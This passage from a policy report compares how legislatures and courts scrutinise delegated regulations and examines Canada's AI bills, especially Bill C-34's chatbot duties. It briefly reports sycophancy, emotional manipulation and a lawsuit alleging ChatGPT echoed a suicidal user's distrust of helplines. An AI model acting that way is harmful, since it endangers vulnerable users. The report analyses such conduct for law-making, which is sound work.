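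Australia gives its legislature a much stronger veto. Ministers must present most regulations to both Houses within six sitting days of registering them. For the next 15 sitting days, any member of either House can give notice of a motion to disallow all or part of the regulations. If that House hasn't dealt with the motion after another 15 sitting days, the regulations lapse. An Australian government therefore can't save its regulations by not making time for a debate, as a British one can. It also needs that House's permission to make substantially the same regulations again within six months.

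In July 2014 the Australian government issued regulations relaxing the duties that financial advisers owe their clients, and in November the Senate restored the stricter duties by disallowing the regulations. Some instruments are exempt from disallowance, however. Ministers are legally expected to consult where appropriate, but their regulations are still valid if they don't.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out a process called *notice and comment*. A federal agency publishes its proposed rule and invites comments, often for 30 or 60 days. It must consider them, respond to the significant ones and explain its reasons when it issues the final rule. If the final rule departs too far from the proposal, the agency may have to start again. Agencies can skip these steps for non-binding guidance, or when they have "good cause", such as an emergency.

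Congress has a smaller role. It can cancel a recent rule by a joint resolution, but the president has to sign the resolution or Congress has to override a veto. A president seldom wants to cancel a rule from their own administration, so the power is useful mainly after a change of president. Congress used the power successfully once in the first twenty years it existed, then 16 times in 2017 and 2018.

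| | Draft published? | Public comment? | Can the legislature amend it? | Can the legislature reject it? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Usually under the affirmative procedure; often not under the negative | Only if the Act requires it or ministers choose to consult | No, with very few exceptions | Yes, either House (the Commons alone on tax) | Yes |
| Canada | Usually, in the *Canada Gazette* | Usually at least 30 days | No | Yes, but normally only after the joint committee proposes it | Yes |
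| Australia | Sometimes | Expected where appropriate, but hard to enforce | No, though either House can strike out part | Yes, either House, unless the instrument is exempt | Yes |
| United States (federal) | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions; the agency must respond | No | Yes, with the president's signature or a veto override | Yes, including the agency's reasons |

### Where regulations get more scrutiny than a bill

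A public bill committee may hear witnesses for only a few days and doesn't have to respond to them. A 60-day consultation on a draft regulation gives an engineer time to test a proposed method of measuring training compute on real hardware and report that it gives the wrong answer. A US agency that proposed the method would have to address that evidence or risk losing in court, whereas a legislator could ignore it and risk bad publicity at most.

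Lawyers also check British regulations systematically. In the 2024–26 session, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments examined 1,324 instruments and reported 138 to Parliament, most often for poor drafting or failure to follow proper practice, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*. In 21 cases it doubted whether the minister had the legal power to make the instrument. The committee reported two of the 33 instruments from the department responsible for AI and two of Ofcom's 14.

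Of the 138 instruments, 137 didn't need Parliament's approval. Departments routinely send drafts of instruments that do need approval to the committee's lawyers, so the departments can fix mistakes before Parliament sees them. But the committee has no authority to consider policy. It could point out that an AI incident-reporting rule was ambiguous, but it couldn't object to giving companies three months to report.

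People can object to a draft regulation during consultation if they know about it and have time to respond. On frontier AI, the companies a rule would bind also hold most of the evidence about how it would work, and they can pay staff to write submissions. Their evidence is often useful, but a regulator that hears from few others may write a rule that is technically sound but requires too little of them. Parliament has the same problem, but MPs are accountable to voters, including those who never read consultation papers.

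### What happens when regulations go to court

Judges can examine regulations after Parliament has dealt with them, even if Parliament barely scrutinised them. In early 2023 the Lords rejected a change to the UK's Public Order Bill that would have let the police restrict protests causing anything "more than minor" disruption. The government then made much the same change by regulations. A motion to block them, one of the nine on UK Parliament's list, failed that June.

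Liberty, a civil liberties group, took the government to court. The High Court ruled in May 2024 that the minister had exceeded her power, and the Court of Appeal agreed a year later. The courts stopped regulations that neither House was willing to stop, but this took almost two years from when the regulations came into force, and the police had used them in the meantime.

The same process can work against a safety rule. Suppose an AI Act lets a minister set "technical requirements" for testing frontier models, and the minister uses this power to require an outside audit. A developer could argue that an audit isn't a technical requirement. If the court agreed, the audit requirement would no longer apply. Even if the developer eventually lost, the regulator might hesitate to enforce the requirement during the case, and each month of delay could be worth a great deal to a company with a model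 ready for release.

American broadband companies successfully challenged *net neutrality* rules in court. The rules, which the Federal Communications Commission adopted in April 2024 after a full round of notice and comment, would have stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. An appeals court suspended them before they took effect and struck them down in January 2025 because it decided that Congress hadn't given the commission the authority to make them.

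If the audit duty were in a British Act, the developer could challenge how the regulator applied it but couldn't get the duty itself struck down. A court can declare that an Act breaches human rights, but the Act remains in force until Parliament changes it. A statute protects the duty less in Canada, Australia and the United States, where courts can strike down statutes that breach the constitution. Even there, the developer couldn't argue that a minister or agency had created the duty without the power to do so, because the legislature would have created it.

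Lawsuits can also protect safety rules. In 1981 the US road safety agency dropped a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency hadn't properly explained its decision. If Congress had repealed the requirement instead, the insurers could not have challenged the repeal for lack of good reasons. A safety group might similarly sue an agency that raised an AI compute threshold so high that no developer met it.

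A government that fears lawsuits can reduce the risk by asking for a broader power. Section 248 is hard to exceed because it allows so much. Regulations made under a narrow power are easier to challenge, which is partly why a narrow power is a safeguard. Legislators who want the regulations to survive in court without giving ministers unlimited discretion need to put the main duties in the Act, so that less depends on the scope of the power.

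### Does deferral mean "no public scrutiny"?

Whether the public gets to examine a rule that is left for later depends on the country and the procedure, though critics sometimes claim it never does. Suppose the seven-day deadline for reporting serious AI incidents is in regulations, and the government wants to extend it to 90 days.

In the UK, if the Act provided for the negative procedure and didn't require consultation, a minister could sign a change to the regulations without asking anyone outside government. An MP could table a motion against it and never get a debate. Under the affirmative procedure, the public would at least see a draft and both Houses would have to vote, but there might still be no consultation.

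In Canada the claim would usually be false. The draft would appear in the *Canada Gazette*, and safety researchers would have about a month to explain why 90 days is too long. But Cabinet could ignore them, the joint committee couldn't object merely because the change was a bad idea, and Parliament would have no effective vote on the policy.

In Australia, by contrast, the minister might consult nobody, and the new deadline could apply before either House had discussed it. A single senator could then make the Senate consider the change, and a majority there could cancel it.

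A US agency would have to publish its proposal, respond to objections and be ready to defend its reasons in court. The claim that regulations get less scrutiny than a bill would therefore be plainly wrong in the US, unless the agency had grounds to skip notice and comment. Congress would probably watch the process without intervening.

In all four countries, an elected member who thought 14 days was a sensible compromise could propose it to the minister or agency, like anyone else, but could make it binding only by getting a new law passed.

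## What happened when Canada left the details of its AI bills to regulations?

The Canadian government has introduced two AI bills that left many of their most important details to regulations. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025 after two and a half years in Parliament. Bill C-34, which covers AI chatbots as well as social media, was in a House of Commons committee at the start of December 2026. Nobody has written a regulation under either, so Canada's experience mostly shows how deferring details affects a bill while legislators are still debating it.

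### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced the Act in June 2022 as the last part of Bill C-27, which was mainly about privacy. Most of its duties fell on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. These companies would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, monitor whether their precautions worked and publish a plain description of each system. They would also have had to tell the minister "as soon as feasible" if a system caused material harm or was likely to. A company that broke these duties could have faced a fine of C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

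The bill left the criteria for a high-impact system to regulations, so a company reading it in 2022 couldn't tell whether the duties would apply to its hiring software, its medical scanner or its chatbot. The company would also have known little about how to comply, because it had to carry out most of the duties "in accordance with the regulations". A few offences didn't depend on regulations. For instance, the bill made it a crime to release an AI system knowing that it was likely to cause someone serious harm, if the harm then happened.

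In March 2023 the industry department published a companion document defending the design. The department wanted an "agile" framework that could keep up with the technology and fit with other countries' rules. The document listed factors to consider in deciding which systems were high-impact, such as how severe the possible harm was and whether people could realistically opt out. It also gave examples, including systems that screen job applicants and systems that identify people from their faces or voices.

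The department's two-year timetable for the first regulations allowed six months for consultation, twelve for drafting, three for consultation on the draft, and three to finish the regulations and bring them into force. The public would therefore have had nine months to comment on the regulations, whereas the government held no public consultation on the Act before introducing the bill.

Critics wanted more in the Act itself. Scassa, the law professor, also objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would oversee enforcement, helped by a commissioner from the minister's department. Sookman, who had suggested spending the two years on a better bill, objected that MPs would be voting on a law without knowing which systems it regulated. Civil society groups and academics asked the minister to take the AI part out of the bill and start again with a proper consultation.

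These complaints need different remedies. An independent regulator would have addressed much of Scassa's concern about the minister. But if that regulator had also defined "high-impact", MPs would still have had to vote without knowing whom the law covered.

### The government fills the gap

In September 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the Commons industry committee that he would amend the bill. By the end of November he had sent it the wording, which listed seven classes of high-impact system. They covered AI used in:

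- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service and at what price
- the processing of biometric information
- the moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- courts and tribunals
- policing

The amendments also created separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than six months after the government introduced the bill.

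The government produced a definition of "high-impact" 17 months after introducing the bill, while the bill was still in committee, which suggests that the term could have been defined without regulations. The government had allowed 24 months for the regulations, but that period never began.

ChatGPT had exposed a larger gap in the bill, as it did in the EU's AI Act, and ministers asked Parliament to fill it with new duties. The amendments would still have let cabinet add, change or remove classes of high-impact system by regulation.

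The committee never voted on any of this. Witnesses had already spent two months giving evidence on the old text. The government had no majority on the committee, which began reviewing Bill C-27 clause by clause in April 2024, got stuck on the privacy provisions and didn't reach the AI part. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

Leaving the details to regulations was not the only reason the bill failed, since the dispute that held up the committee was about privacy. But the government spent more than a year defending the omission of those details before it supplied them. Without that delay, the AI part of the bill might have reached a vote.

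### A narrower bill

The culture minister, Marc Miller, introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Geist's *Everything All At Once* describes it as the government's third attempt at an online harms law. The second, Bill C-63, died at the same time as the AI Act.

C-34 would do much less about AI than the 2022 bill. It regulates what chatbots tell the public and how they behave in conversation. It has no general duties for AI used in hiring or policing, and it wouldn't require a developer to report that a model had escaped its test environment. Geist considers the chatbot duties reasonable and similar to those in California and New York, but he objects to how much of the law is missing.

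The day after the government introduced the bill, Geist published a count of 50 decisions that the bill leaves for later. Nineteen belong to cabinet and 31 to a new Digital Safety Commission that has no members, staff or funding model. His count excludes the Commission's guidelines, its rulings on individual companies and seven more cabinet decisions needed to set the Commission up.

The figure of 31 matches section 126(1) of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which lists the Commission's powers to make regulations in paragraphs (a) to (z) and (z.1) to (z.5). One can reach the figure of 19 by counting every decision that the new Digital Safety Act gives to cabinet, but three of these aren't rules for companies: choosing the responsible minister, asking the Commission for hearings or reports, and setting the date when the Act takes effect. Without them, cabinet has 16.

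Geist's total is therefore sound, but it counts trivial and important decisions equally. For example, paragraph (z.5) covers how a company must publish a notice of its own violation, while paragraph (i) lets the Commission impose safety measures under five sections, three of them on chatbots.

About 29 of the 50 decisions affect chatbots, with 9 left to cabinet and 20 to the Commission. Fewer than ten of those 29 determine which chatbots the law covers, when it starts or what safety measures companies must take. Most of the others concern records, reports, fees and researchers' access to data, details that few people would expect to find in an Act.

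### What the bill requires of chatbots

| Subject | What the bill settles | What it leaves open | Who decides later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "chatbot service" (section 2) | A public AI system that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Which single-purpose systems are exempt | Cabinet |
| Services with duties (section 7) | Those with a "significant" number of users, plus smaller ones that pose a significant risk | The number, how to count users, and which smaller services to include | Cabinet |
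| Protection of children (section 21) | A duty to build in the design features listed in regulations | All of the features | Commission |
| Harmful content (sections 49 and 50) | A duty to take "adequate" measures against seven kinds of content | Specific compulsory measures | Commission |
| Users in crisis (sections 51 and 52) | A duty to interrupt the conversation and refer the user to a crisis service | Further compulsory measures | Commission |
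| Harmful behaviour (sections 53 and 54) | A duty to take "adequate" measures against four kinds of behaviour | More kinds of behaviour, and specific compulsory measures | Commission |
| Start date (section 130) | Nothing | The date | Cabinet |

Section 51 contains the most complete of these duties, and a company could start designing for it without waiting for any regulation. The company must have measures in place that make the chatbot immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human being. Geist calls this the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge.

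The duty still falls short of what some advocates want. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, argues in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026) that companies should have to recognise signs of distress, direct the user to help and then end the conversation. Section 51 requires an interruption but does not stop the chatbot from resuming afterwards.

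Section 52 lets the Commission add measures, but only for situations in which a user "expresses" one of the same thoughts or intentions. The Commission could probably use this power to require that the conversation end. It might have more trouble requiring companies to look for distress that a user hasn't put into words, and a company could challenge such a regulation in court.

The duties on content and behaviour are vaguer. For social media, the bill lists factors the Commission must weigh when deciding whether a company's measures against harmful content are adequate, including how well the measures work and how large the service is. The equivalent sections on chatbots have no such list. A chatbot company would learn what "adequate" means only from later regulations or guidelines, or when the Commission took action against it.

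Section 53 names four kinds of behaviour that companies must guard against:

- posing as a human
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice on that basis
- using manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that may cut the user off from other people or from reality
- encouraging suicide, self-harm or serious violence

The Commission can add to the bill's four kinds of behaviour by regulation. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told The Canadian Press that the government needs to address sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to affirm whatever a user tells them, which can be dangerous for people with delusions. A chatbot could do that without trying to build an attachment, so the Commission might need to add sycophancy. The power to do so is useful because few legislators would have thought of sycophancy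 five years ago, and the four kinds of behaviour already in the bill would apply until the Commission adds others.

The bill puts off the main decision about notifying the police, which is whether to make companies do it. The Commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police of a threat to someone's life, but companies wouldn't have to follow them. Companies would have to disclose any criteria of their own and how many times they had notified the police. The minister must start a review within three years of the relevant section taking effect, and the review must recommend whether to make notification compulsory. The report could reach Parliament more than a year after that, and Parliament would then need to pass another law to impose the requirement.

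Geist supports this approach because he thinks compulsory reporting would encourage companies to monitor private conversations. That is a serious argument for this deferral, which is also more defensible than most in the bill because the government has a specific question, a way to collect evidence on it and a date to start answering it.

### How a duty can apply to nobody

Section 51 binds the operator of a "regulated chatbot service". A chatbot qualifies if it has at least the number of users set in cabinet regulations. Cabinet can also designate a service with fewer users if it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada.

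Both routes depend on the number. Until cabinet sets it, no chatbot can be above or below it, so on the plain wording of the bill no chatbot has any of these duties. Until then, cabinet couldn't even designate a small companion app it already knew to be dangerous.

Suppose Parliament passes the bill and cabinet brings it into force without setting the number. A user tells a popular chatbot that he is planning to kill himself, and the chatbot carries on as if he hadn't. The company hasn't broken section 51, because the section doesn't apply to it. The Commission can't order it to change anything or impose the maximum penalty, which is C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. If the user dies, his family has to rely on other law.

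Kristie Carrier, from New Brunswick, is already suing OpenAI in California over the death of her daughter Alice, who died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT at first directed Alice to seek help but later echoed her distrust of helplines. The court hasn't tested these allegations, and OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press. If section 51 had applied, OpenAI would have needed measures to interrupt such conversations and refer the user to a human, even if she distrusted helplines. Carrier is also asking for "hard stops" in conversations about self-harm and for independent safety audits, neither of which the bill expressly requires.

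Cabinet would keep a lot of control over coverage even after it set a number. It can divide chatbots into types and choose a different number for each, and the bill gives it no guidance beyond the word "significant". Geist points out that the definition of a chatbot service depends on what a system can do, so it would include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as companion apps. Cabinet couldn't use the exemption in section 2 for these assistants, because it applies only to systems that "exclusively" serve a particular purpose. But Cabinet could make them a separate type and set a number that few or none of them reach.

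The bill handles another important number much better. Social media companies must take down sexual images of children, and intimate images shared without consent, within 24 hours unless regulations set a different period. Geist cites this as a rule that looks fixed but isn't, and he is right that cabinet could weaken it. But once the duty applied to a company, the 24-hour deadline would hold even if cabinet never wrote a regulation about it.

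The chatbot section could likewise cover every chatbot service with, say, a million users in Canada until cabinet chose a different number. A million might be the wrong figure, but cabinet could correct it, and section 51 would protect people in the meantime.

### The government's defence

Ministers defend the gaps mainly as flexibility. When a reporter asked which age-checking methods the government had in mind, Miller replied that there would "be a back and forth with platforms" about what was adequate and protected privacy. Karadeglija and Lee (2026), in *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*, also report that he explained the lack of an age limit for chatbots by saying they could be very damaging to children but also useful in education, and that the government would keep a close eye on them.

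Consulting companies is a reasonable way to choose a method of age verification, because they know the technology well and it will keep changing. It is a weaker reason for leaving the user threshold out of the bill. Companies could tell ministers how many users each chatbot has, but legislators should decide how large a chatbot must be before it has to help a suicidal user. Companies also have an obvious interest in a high threshold.

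Supporters can also point out that the public will see drafts. Section 126(2) requires the Commission to publish every proposed regulation in the *Canada Gazette* and give companies and other interested people a reasonable opportunity to comment. This legal duty is stronger than Canada's usual practice of publishing drafts as a matter of cabinet policy. The Commission must also consult the Privacy Commissioner on several subjects, including design features for children, and explain why if it rejects the advice.

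But section 126(2) covers only the Commission. The bill places no such duty on cabinet, which sets the user threshold, chooses the exemptions and picks the start date. The public would therefore have a legal right to comment on rules for the button people use to report a bad answer, but not on which chatbots the law covers. Cabinet would probably still publish a draft of the threshold under its general policy, but it could exempt itself from that policy.

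Another defence is that a complete bill would be too long. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) rejects as implausible one MP's claim to the Commons in October that settling all the issues would take 1,500 pages. The bill is nearly 100 pages long, so the MP's figure allows about 28 extra pages for each of the 50 decisions. A few might need that much. Detailed design standards for children's accounts could be long, and they would need frequent revision, so they belong in regulations. The user threshold for chatbots would take one line, and a list of exempt purposes perhaps half a page.

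Safety advocates and civil libertarians dislike these gaps for nearly opposite reasons. Tessari L'Allié told The Canadian Press that the bill was a valuable start if legislators drafted it well and the government made good use of the regulations. He thinks rules like these would probably have saved many lives, so he worries that weak regulations could make them ineffective. Geist worries more about a powerful Commission and age checks for most of the population. Neither can tell much from the bill, because a future cabinet and Commission could use the same powers to do almost nothing or to go much further than Parliament expected.

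### Eighteen months, or more

The government expects to need 12 to 18 months after the bill passes to write the regulations and get the Commission at least partly working, according to Geist (2026). If Parliament passed the bill in April 2027, this work would finish between April and October 2028, more than two years after Tumbler Ridge. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, gave the same estimate in the Commons but added "or more".

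Setting up the Commission would take much of that time. Cabinet has to appoint three to five members, though the chair can exercise all of the Commission's powers alone until at least two others are in office. The Commission must then hire staff, consult, publish its drafts and consider the comments.

Cabinet can set the user threshold for chatbots without the Commission's recommendation, which it does need to create a new category of online service. It could set the threshold on the day the Act takes effect, and the duty in section 51 would apply immediately, even if the Commission wasn't yet ready to enforce it.

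The government appears willing to move that quickly on social media. Under its plan, the ban on accounts for children under 16 would begin first, and companies could win exemptions later by satisfying the Commission that they had adequate safeguards. The media policy blogger howardalaw (2026) points out in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* that the Commission may not be running when the ban starts. In that case, companies would have to check users' ages and would have nowhere to apply for an exemption. Delays under the same bill would therefore leave chatbot companies with no duties until cabinet acted, but keep social media companies under the ban until the Commission exempted them.

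MPs debated the bill for several days in October and sent it to the Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Miller testified around the end of the month and said repeatedly that he was "open to amendments". By 5 December only one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year. howardalaw doubts that many opposition proposals will succeed, because the government now has a majority.

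Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, suggested two changes to the committee that would reduce the problems of deferral. She advised MPs to delay the ban until the Commission can examine companies' safety plans and grant exemptions. She also wants the Act to require those plans to address addictive design, recommendation algorithms, content moderation and interactive safeguards. Companies would then know what to prepare before the Commission wrote anything, and a later Commission couldn't drop those subjects unless Parliament amended the Act. Neither change would set the number of users at which section 51 begins to apply.

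## Does a government majority weaken scrutiny?

A government with a majority can usually pass a framework bill without accepting any amendment it dislikes, and then write the missing rules itself. Opponents can still question ministers, call witnesses and propose changes, but they can't make the government agree. The majority matters most while the bill is in Parliament, because a minority government may have almost as much freedom when it writes the regulations.

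### From the bill to the regulations

Suppose an opposition MP wants Canada's Bill C-34 to cover every chatbot with at least a million users, instead of letting cabinet choose the number. Government MPs approve the bill in principle at second reading, and can pass a *closure* motion to end a long debate. The bill then goes to a committee, where the MP's party can propose the amendment and invite witnesses who support it. But a government majority on the committee decides how long the hearings last and can vote the amendment down. The House then passes the bill without the number.

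Cabinet can later set the threshold at five million by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. Even if the joint committee that reviews regulations found a legal fault in that regulation and proposed revoking it, the government could force a debate in the Commons and win the vote.

A majority helps British ministers pass a bill and then any regulations under it that need Parliament's approval, but losing the majority may not make much difference to the regulations. Theresa May's Conservatives lost theirs in 2017 and governed with the support of a small Northern Irish party, yet the Commons didn't reject any statutory instruments, such as regulations, before the next election. When MPs can't amend an instrument, they have to accept or reject all of it, and many would probably accept a flawed safety rule rather than have none. A minority government has to bargain over the text of a bill,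 but it doesn't have to bargain over regulations in the same way.

Page, in *Law and the Construction of Policy*, points out that European governments largely delegate power to themselves, because the executive that drafts the bill also drafts the regulations. The US Congress may be delegating to an administration that the other party controls, so it has more reason to be careful about what it delegates.

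### When do legislators write detailed laws?

Huber and Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) presents a theory that legislators write more detailed laws when they disagree with the people who will carry them out and have the time and expertise to write the detail. In this theory, legislators leave officials more choice when the subject is technical or when they have other ways to control officials, such as a veto over regulations.

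American states offered a good test because they were all legislating on the same programme at about the same time. In *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of the book, Huber and Shipan examined all the bills states enacted over two years that affected recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They found that how much policy detail the bills contained depended on factors such as whether different parties controlled the legislature and the governorship, how professional the legislature was and whether it could veto regulations.

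Another chapter, *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, extends the test to 19 parliamentary democracies. These had no common programme like Medicaid, so Huber and Shipan compared labour laws, which sometimes differed greatly. For example, Ireland's law against sexual harassment was precise, while Germany's was vague.

The theory fairly clearly implies that under a single-party majority, the MPs whose votes pass an AI bill have little reason to insist on detail, because they expect their own ministers to fill in the gaps. An opposition party whose votes the government needed would have much more reason to insist, because it would have no part in cabinet's decision on the threshold.

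Later research on the United States mostly supports this. In a conference paper, Shaffer describes a consistent finding that legislators delegate less when they conflict more with the executive. But Shaffer (2021) analyzed nearly all federal laws from 1990 to 2014 and found a related pattern only among important laws, which set up more complex arrangements for carrying them out when government was divided between the parties. A major AI safety Act would presumably count as important.

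Discretion is hard to measure. Huber and Shipan used the length of laws, reasoning that longer laws contain more instructions. Bolton and Thrower (2015) object that length reflects the constraints in a law more than the power it delegates. Bill C-34 would look detailed by page count, for example, even though it leaves 50 decisions for later.

Page has a more basic objection. He examined 1,150 laws that Germany, France, the UK, Sweden and the US passed in 2014, and argues that much of the variation comes from national drafting habits and how courts read statutes, rather than from legislators' decisions about how much to delegate. Swedish statutes can be brief partly because judges also consult the reports and debates behind them, so a short law there doesn't necessarily leave ministers free to do as they like.

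These studies give good reasons to expect a majority government to leave more out of a bill, but they are not enough to predict how much more it would leave out of an AI Act.

### Coalition partners check each other

A majority made up of two or more parties behaves differently because each minister drafts bills for the whole coalition but may favour their own party's policy (Martin and Vanberg, 2005, *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review*). The other parties can use the legislature to pull a bill back to what the coalition agreed.

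An AI bill can illustrate the model. Possible laws range from 0, with no outside audits of frontier models, to 10, with strict audits of all of them. The minister's party wants 0, its partner wants 10, and they have agreed on 5. Amending the minister's bill takes effort, which the partner considers equivalent to losing 2 points. The partner will therefore accept any bill at 3 or above (5 − 2) and amend anything lower. If the partner wanted only 3 and the two had agreed on 1.5, the threshold would be −0.5, so the minister could propose no audits at all and the partner would not amend the bill.

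Ministers sometimes introduce a bill that they expect their coalition partner to amend, because introducing it lets them show their own voters what they wanted. The model therefore predicts more amendments to bills that divide the coalition.

Martin and Vanberg studied 336 government bills from Germany and the Netherlands. They counted how many articles legislators changed, deleted or added, and used a survey of experts to estimate how far apart the parties were on each subject. The average bill had about eight articles and about four changes, while roughly 30% of bills passed unchanged. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement within the coalition raised the expected number of changes by about 30%.

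Disagreement between the minister and the opposition had no detectable effect on the number of changes to a bill, even though it was nearly four times as large on average as disagreement between the minister and the coalition partner. That is discouraging for anyone relying on the opposition to improve an AI bill. Bills also had about 27% fewer changes when the partner had a junior minister in the department, perhaps because the partner had already settled its objections there.

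The results are limited because counting articles gives a new audit requirement the same weight as a minor correction. They also come only from majority coalitions in two countries with strong committees. Martin and Vanberg expect coalition partners to find it harder to scrutinise each other's bills in systems like Westminster's, where committees have less power to rewrite them.

Later work supports the main idea but gives the opposition a larger role. *Coalition Government, Legislative Institutions, and Public Policy in Parliamentary Democracies* (Martin and Vanberg, 2020) tested whether strong legislatures help coalition partners enforce compromises. According to *Does Stronger Parliament Enforce Coalitions?*, a summary of that article, legislative strength made a significant difference to social protection policy across 15 democracies. *Government dominance and the role of opposition in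 parliamentary democracies* (König, 2022) used about 7,400 bills from Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands and found that opposition support matters too. That support can even discourage amendments, because a coalition partner that chairs the committee may not want to share the credit with the opposition.

Deferral also weakens the check that a coalition partner provides. The partner can amend the minister's bill in committee, but usually can't amend the minister's regulations. If an audit requirement is left to regulations, the partner has to negotiate it inside the government, where outsiders won't see the argument.

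### Canada's two AI bills

Canada has tried to pass AI legislation under both minority and majority governments. The Liberals had a minority while the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was before Parliament. They introduced Bill C-34 about six weeks after taking control of the Commons committees.

The Liberals gained their majority through defections after the general election. Global News' *Liberals to seek control of House committees after securing majority* explains that they won 169 seats in April 2025, three short of a majority. Five opposition MPs then joined them, and they won three by-elections on 13 April 2026, which brought them to 174. The by-elections were all for seats the Liberals had won in 2025, so those wins didn't add to their 2025 total.

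The three winners took their seats on 27 April. Andrew Scheer, the opposition's leader in the House, complained in Lethbridge News Now's *Liberals formalize majority, pass motion to restructure committees* (2026) that their first vote was for a closure motion. The House of Commons' *Journals No. 111* (2026) record that closure passed by 173 votes to 163. That evening MPs voted by 178 to 162 to give the Liberals seven of the 12 seats on most committees. The Conservatives have four and the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, has one.

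Two more Liberals joined the heritage committee, which is now considering C-34. Its Liberal chair votes only to break a tie, so the Liberals can win votes six to five. Before the change, the Conservatives and the Bloc could outvote them five to four. The Liberals also gained a seat on the joint committee that reviews regulations.

| | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|
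| Government | Minority | Majority |
| Who could carry an amendment in committee | The Liberals with another party's support, or the opposition parties together | The Liberals alone, or the opposition with at least one Liberal vote |
| Amendments | The minister supplied wording, but the committee never voted on it | Votes due in the new year |
| Result by 5 December 2026 | Died in January 2025 | In committee |

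In its opening speech on the committee changes, published by openparliament.ca, the government called it a long-standing principle that a party with a majority in the House also has one on its committees. It also pointed out that no opposition MP would lose a seat and that all of them could still propose amendments. Steven MacKinnon, the government's House leader, denied that it would rush bills through (Duggan, 2026, *MacKinnon defends Liberal move to seize control of House committees*).

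The Liberals followed a real convention and broke no rule. But proposing an amendment isn't much use without the votes to pass it. The change was soon visible on the ethics committee. In April, Liberal members talked for 17 hours to prevent an inquiry into a possible conflict of interest involving the finance minister, then agreed to invite him to testify. Lord (2026) reports in *Liberals shut down debate over proposed probe into B.C. condo buyout plan* that by July the Liberals had the votes to shut down a Conservative attempt to investigate a housing plan. The Conservatives had tried to keep an opposition majority on that committee and two others, but lost by 172 votes to 168.

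Under the minority government, the industry committee could insist that the minister hand over his promised amendments to the first AI bill. Sookman thought the amendments fell well short because they left the key obligations to regulations and set no principles to guide those regulations. The committee's pressure therefore produced a definition but did little to specify the duties.

The comparison can't prove that the majority made the difference. The bills cover different subjects, and C-34 followed a mass shooting that made chatbots a national issue. A dispute over privacy also delayed the first bill, and for much of that time the New Democrats had a deal to keep the government in office. C-34 isn't finished, and the minister may still accept major changes.

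The minority government introduced the less detailed bill, though ministers may have learned from criticism of it before they wrote C-34. A government can propose leaving details for later without a majority, but a majority makes it easier to pass such a proposal.

### Upper houses

A majority in the lower house gives a government less power where a second chamber can refuse to agree. No party has had a majority in the House of Lords since most hereditary peers left in 1999, and peers often defeat governments on bills. They usually give way if the Commons insists, partly because they are unelected.

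The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 shows how far the Lords can get against a very large Commons majority. Peers voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted material they used in training, and the government removed the requirement each time. Peers eventually gave in, having prolonged the public argument. The final Act makes ministers publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, but it puts no disclosure duty on the companies.

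Canada's Senate is also unelected, and most of its members don't belong to the governing party's caucus. It can amend C-34 after the Commons passes it, but senators also tend to back down when the Commons rejects their changes.

Australia's Senate is elected, so its members have less reason to give way. States elect senators by proportional representation, which makes it hard for one party to win control. After the 2025 election, Labor held 94 of the 150 seats in the lower house but fewer than 30 of the 76 in the Senate. A government in that position needs other parties' votes to pass an AI bill, and needs their votes again to keep its regulations in force if a senator moves to disallow them. In Canada, by contrast, lacking a majority in the House of Commons limits a government mainly while the House is considering the bill.

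Australian governments have occasionally controlled both chambers of parliament, most recently between 2005 and 2007. In late 2005, John Howard's government passed a major rewrite of workplace law, known as WorkChoices, within about six weeks. The law left regulations to define which terms employers and workers couldn't put in their agreements, and the opposition didn't have the Senate votes to disallow them. Critics fear something similar from a framework AI bill.

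An independent upper house doesn't necessarily make AI safer. The Senate could disallow a weak testing rule, but it could also disallow a strict one if parties that disliked it for different reasons voted together.

### If the majority wins anyway, does it matter where the rule is?

A sceptic could say this argument is only about procedure. A majority government that wants a threshold of five million users can vote down a lower number in committee or set five million by regulation, and the same chatbots are exempt either way.

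A bill still brings out public evidence, such as Laidlaw's advice to the committee on C-34, and hearings give MPs a chance to examine the gaps, but they may not use it. For example, howardalaw reports that the minister didn't respond to Laidlaw's idea of listing what safety plans must cover, and that Conservative MPs didn't ask the senior officials beside him how they would avoid starting the social media ban before the regulator was ready. The Conservatives have put much of their effort into attacking the bill's definition of hate. A good consultation on draft regulations can gather much of the same evidence as a bill.

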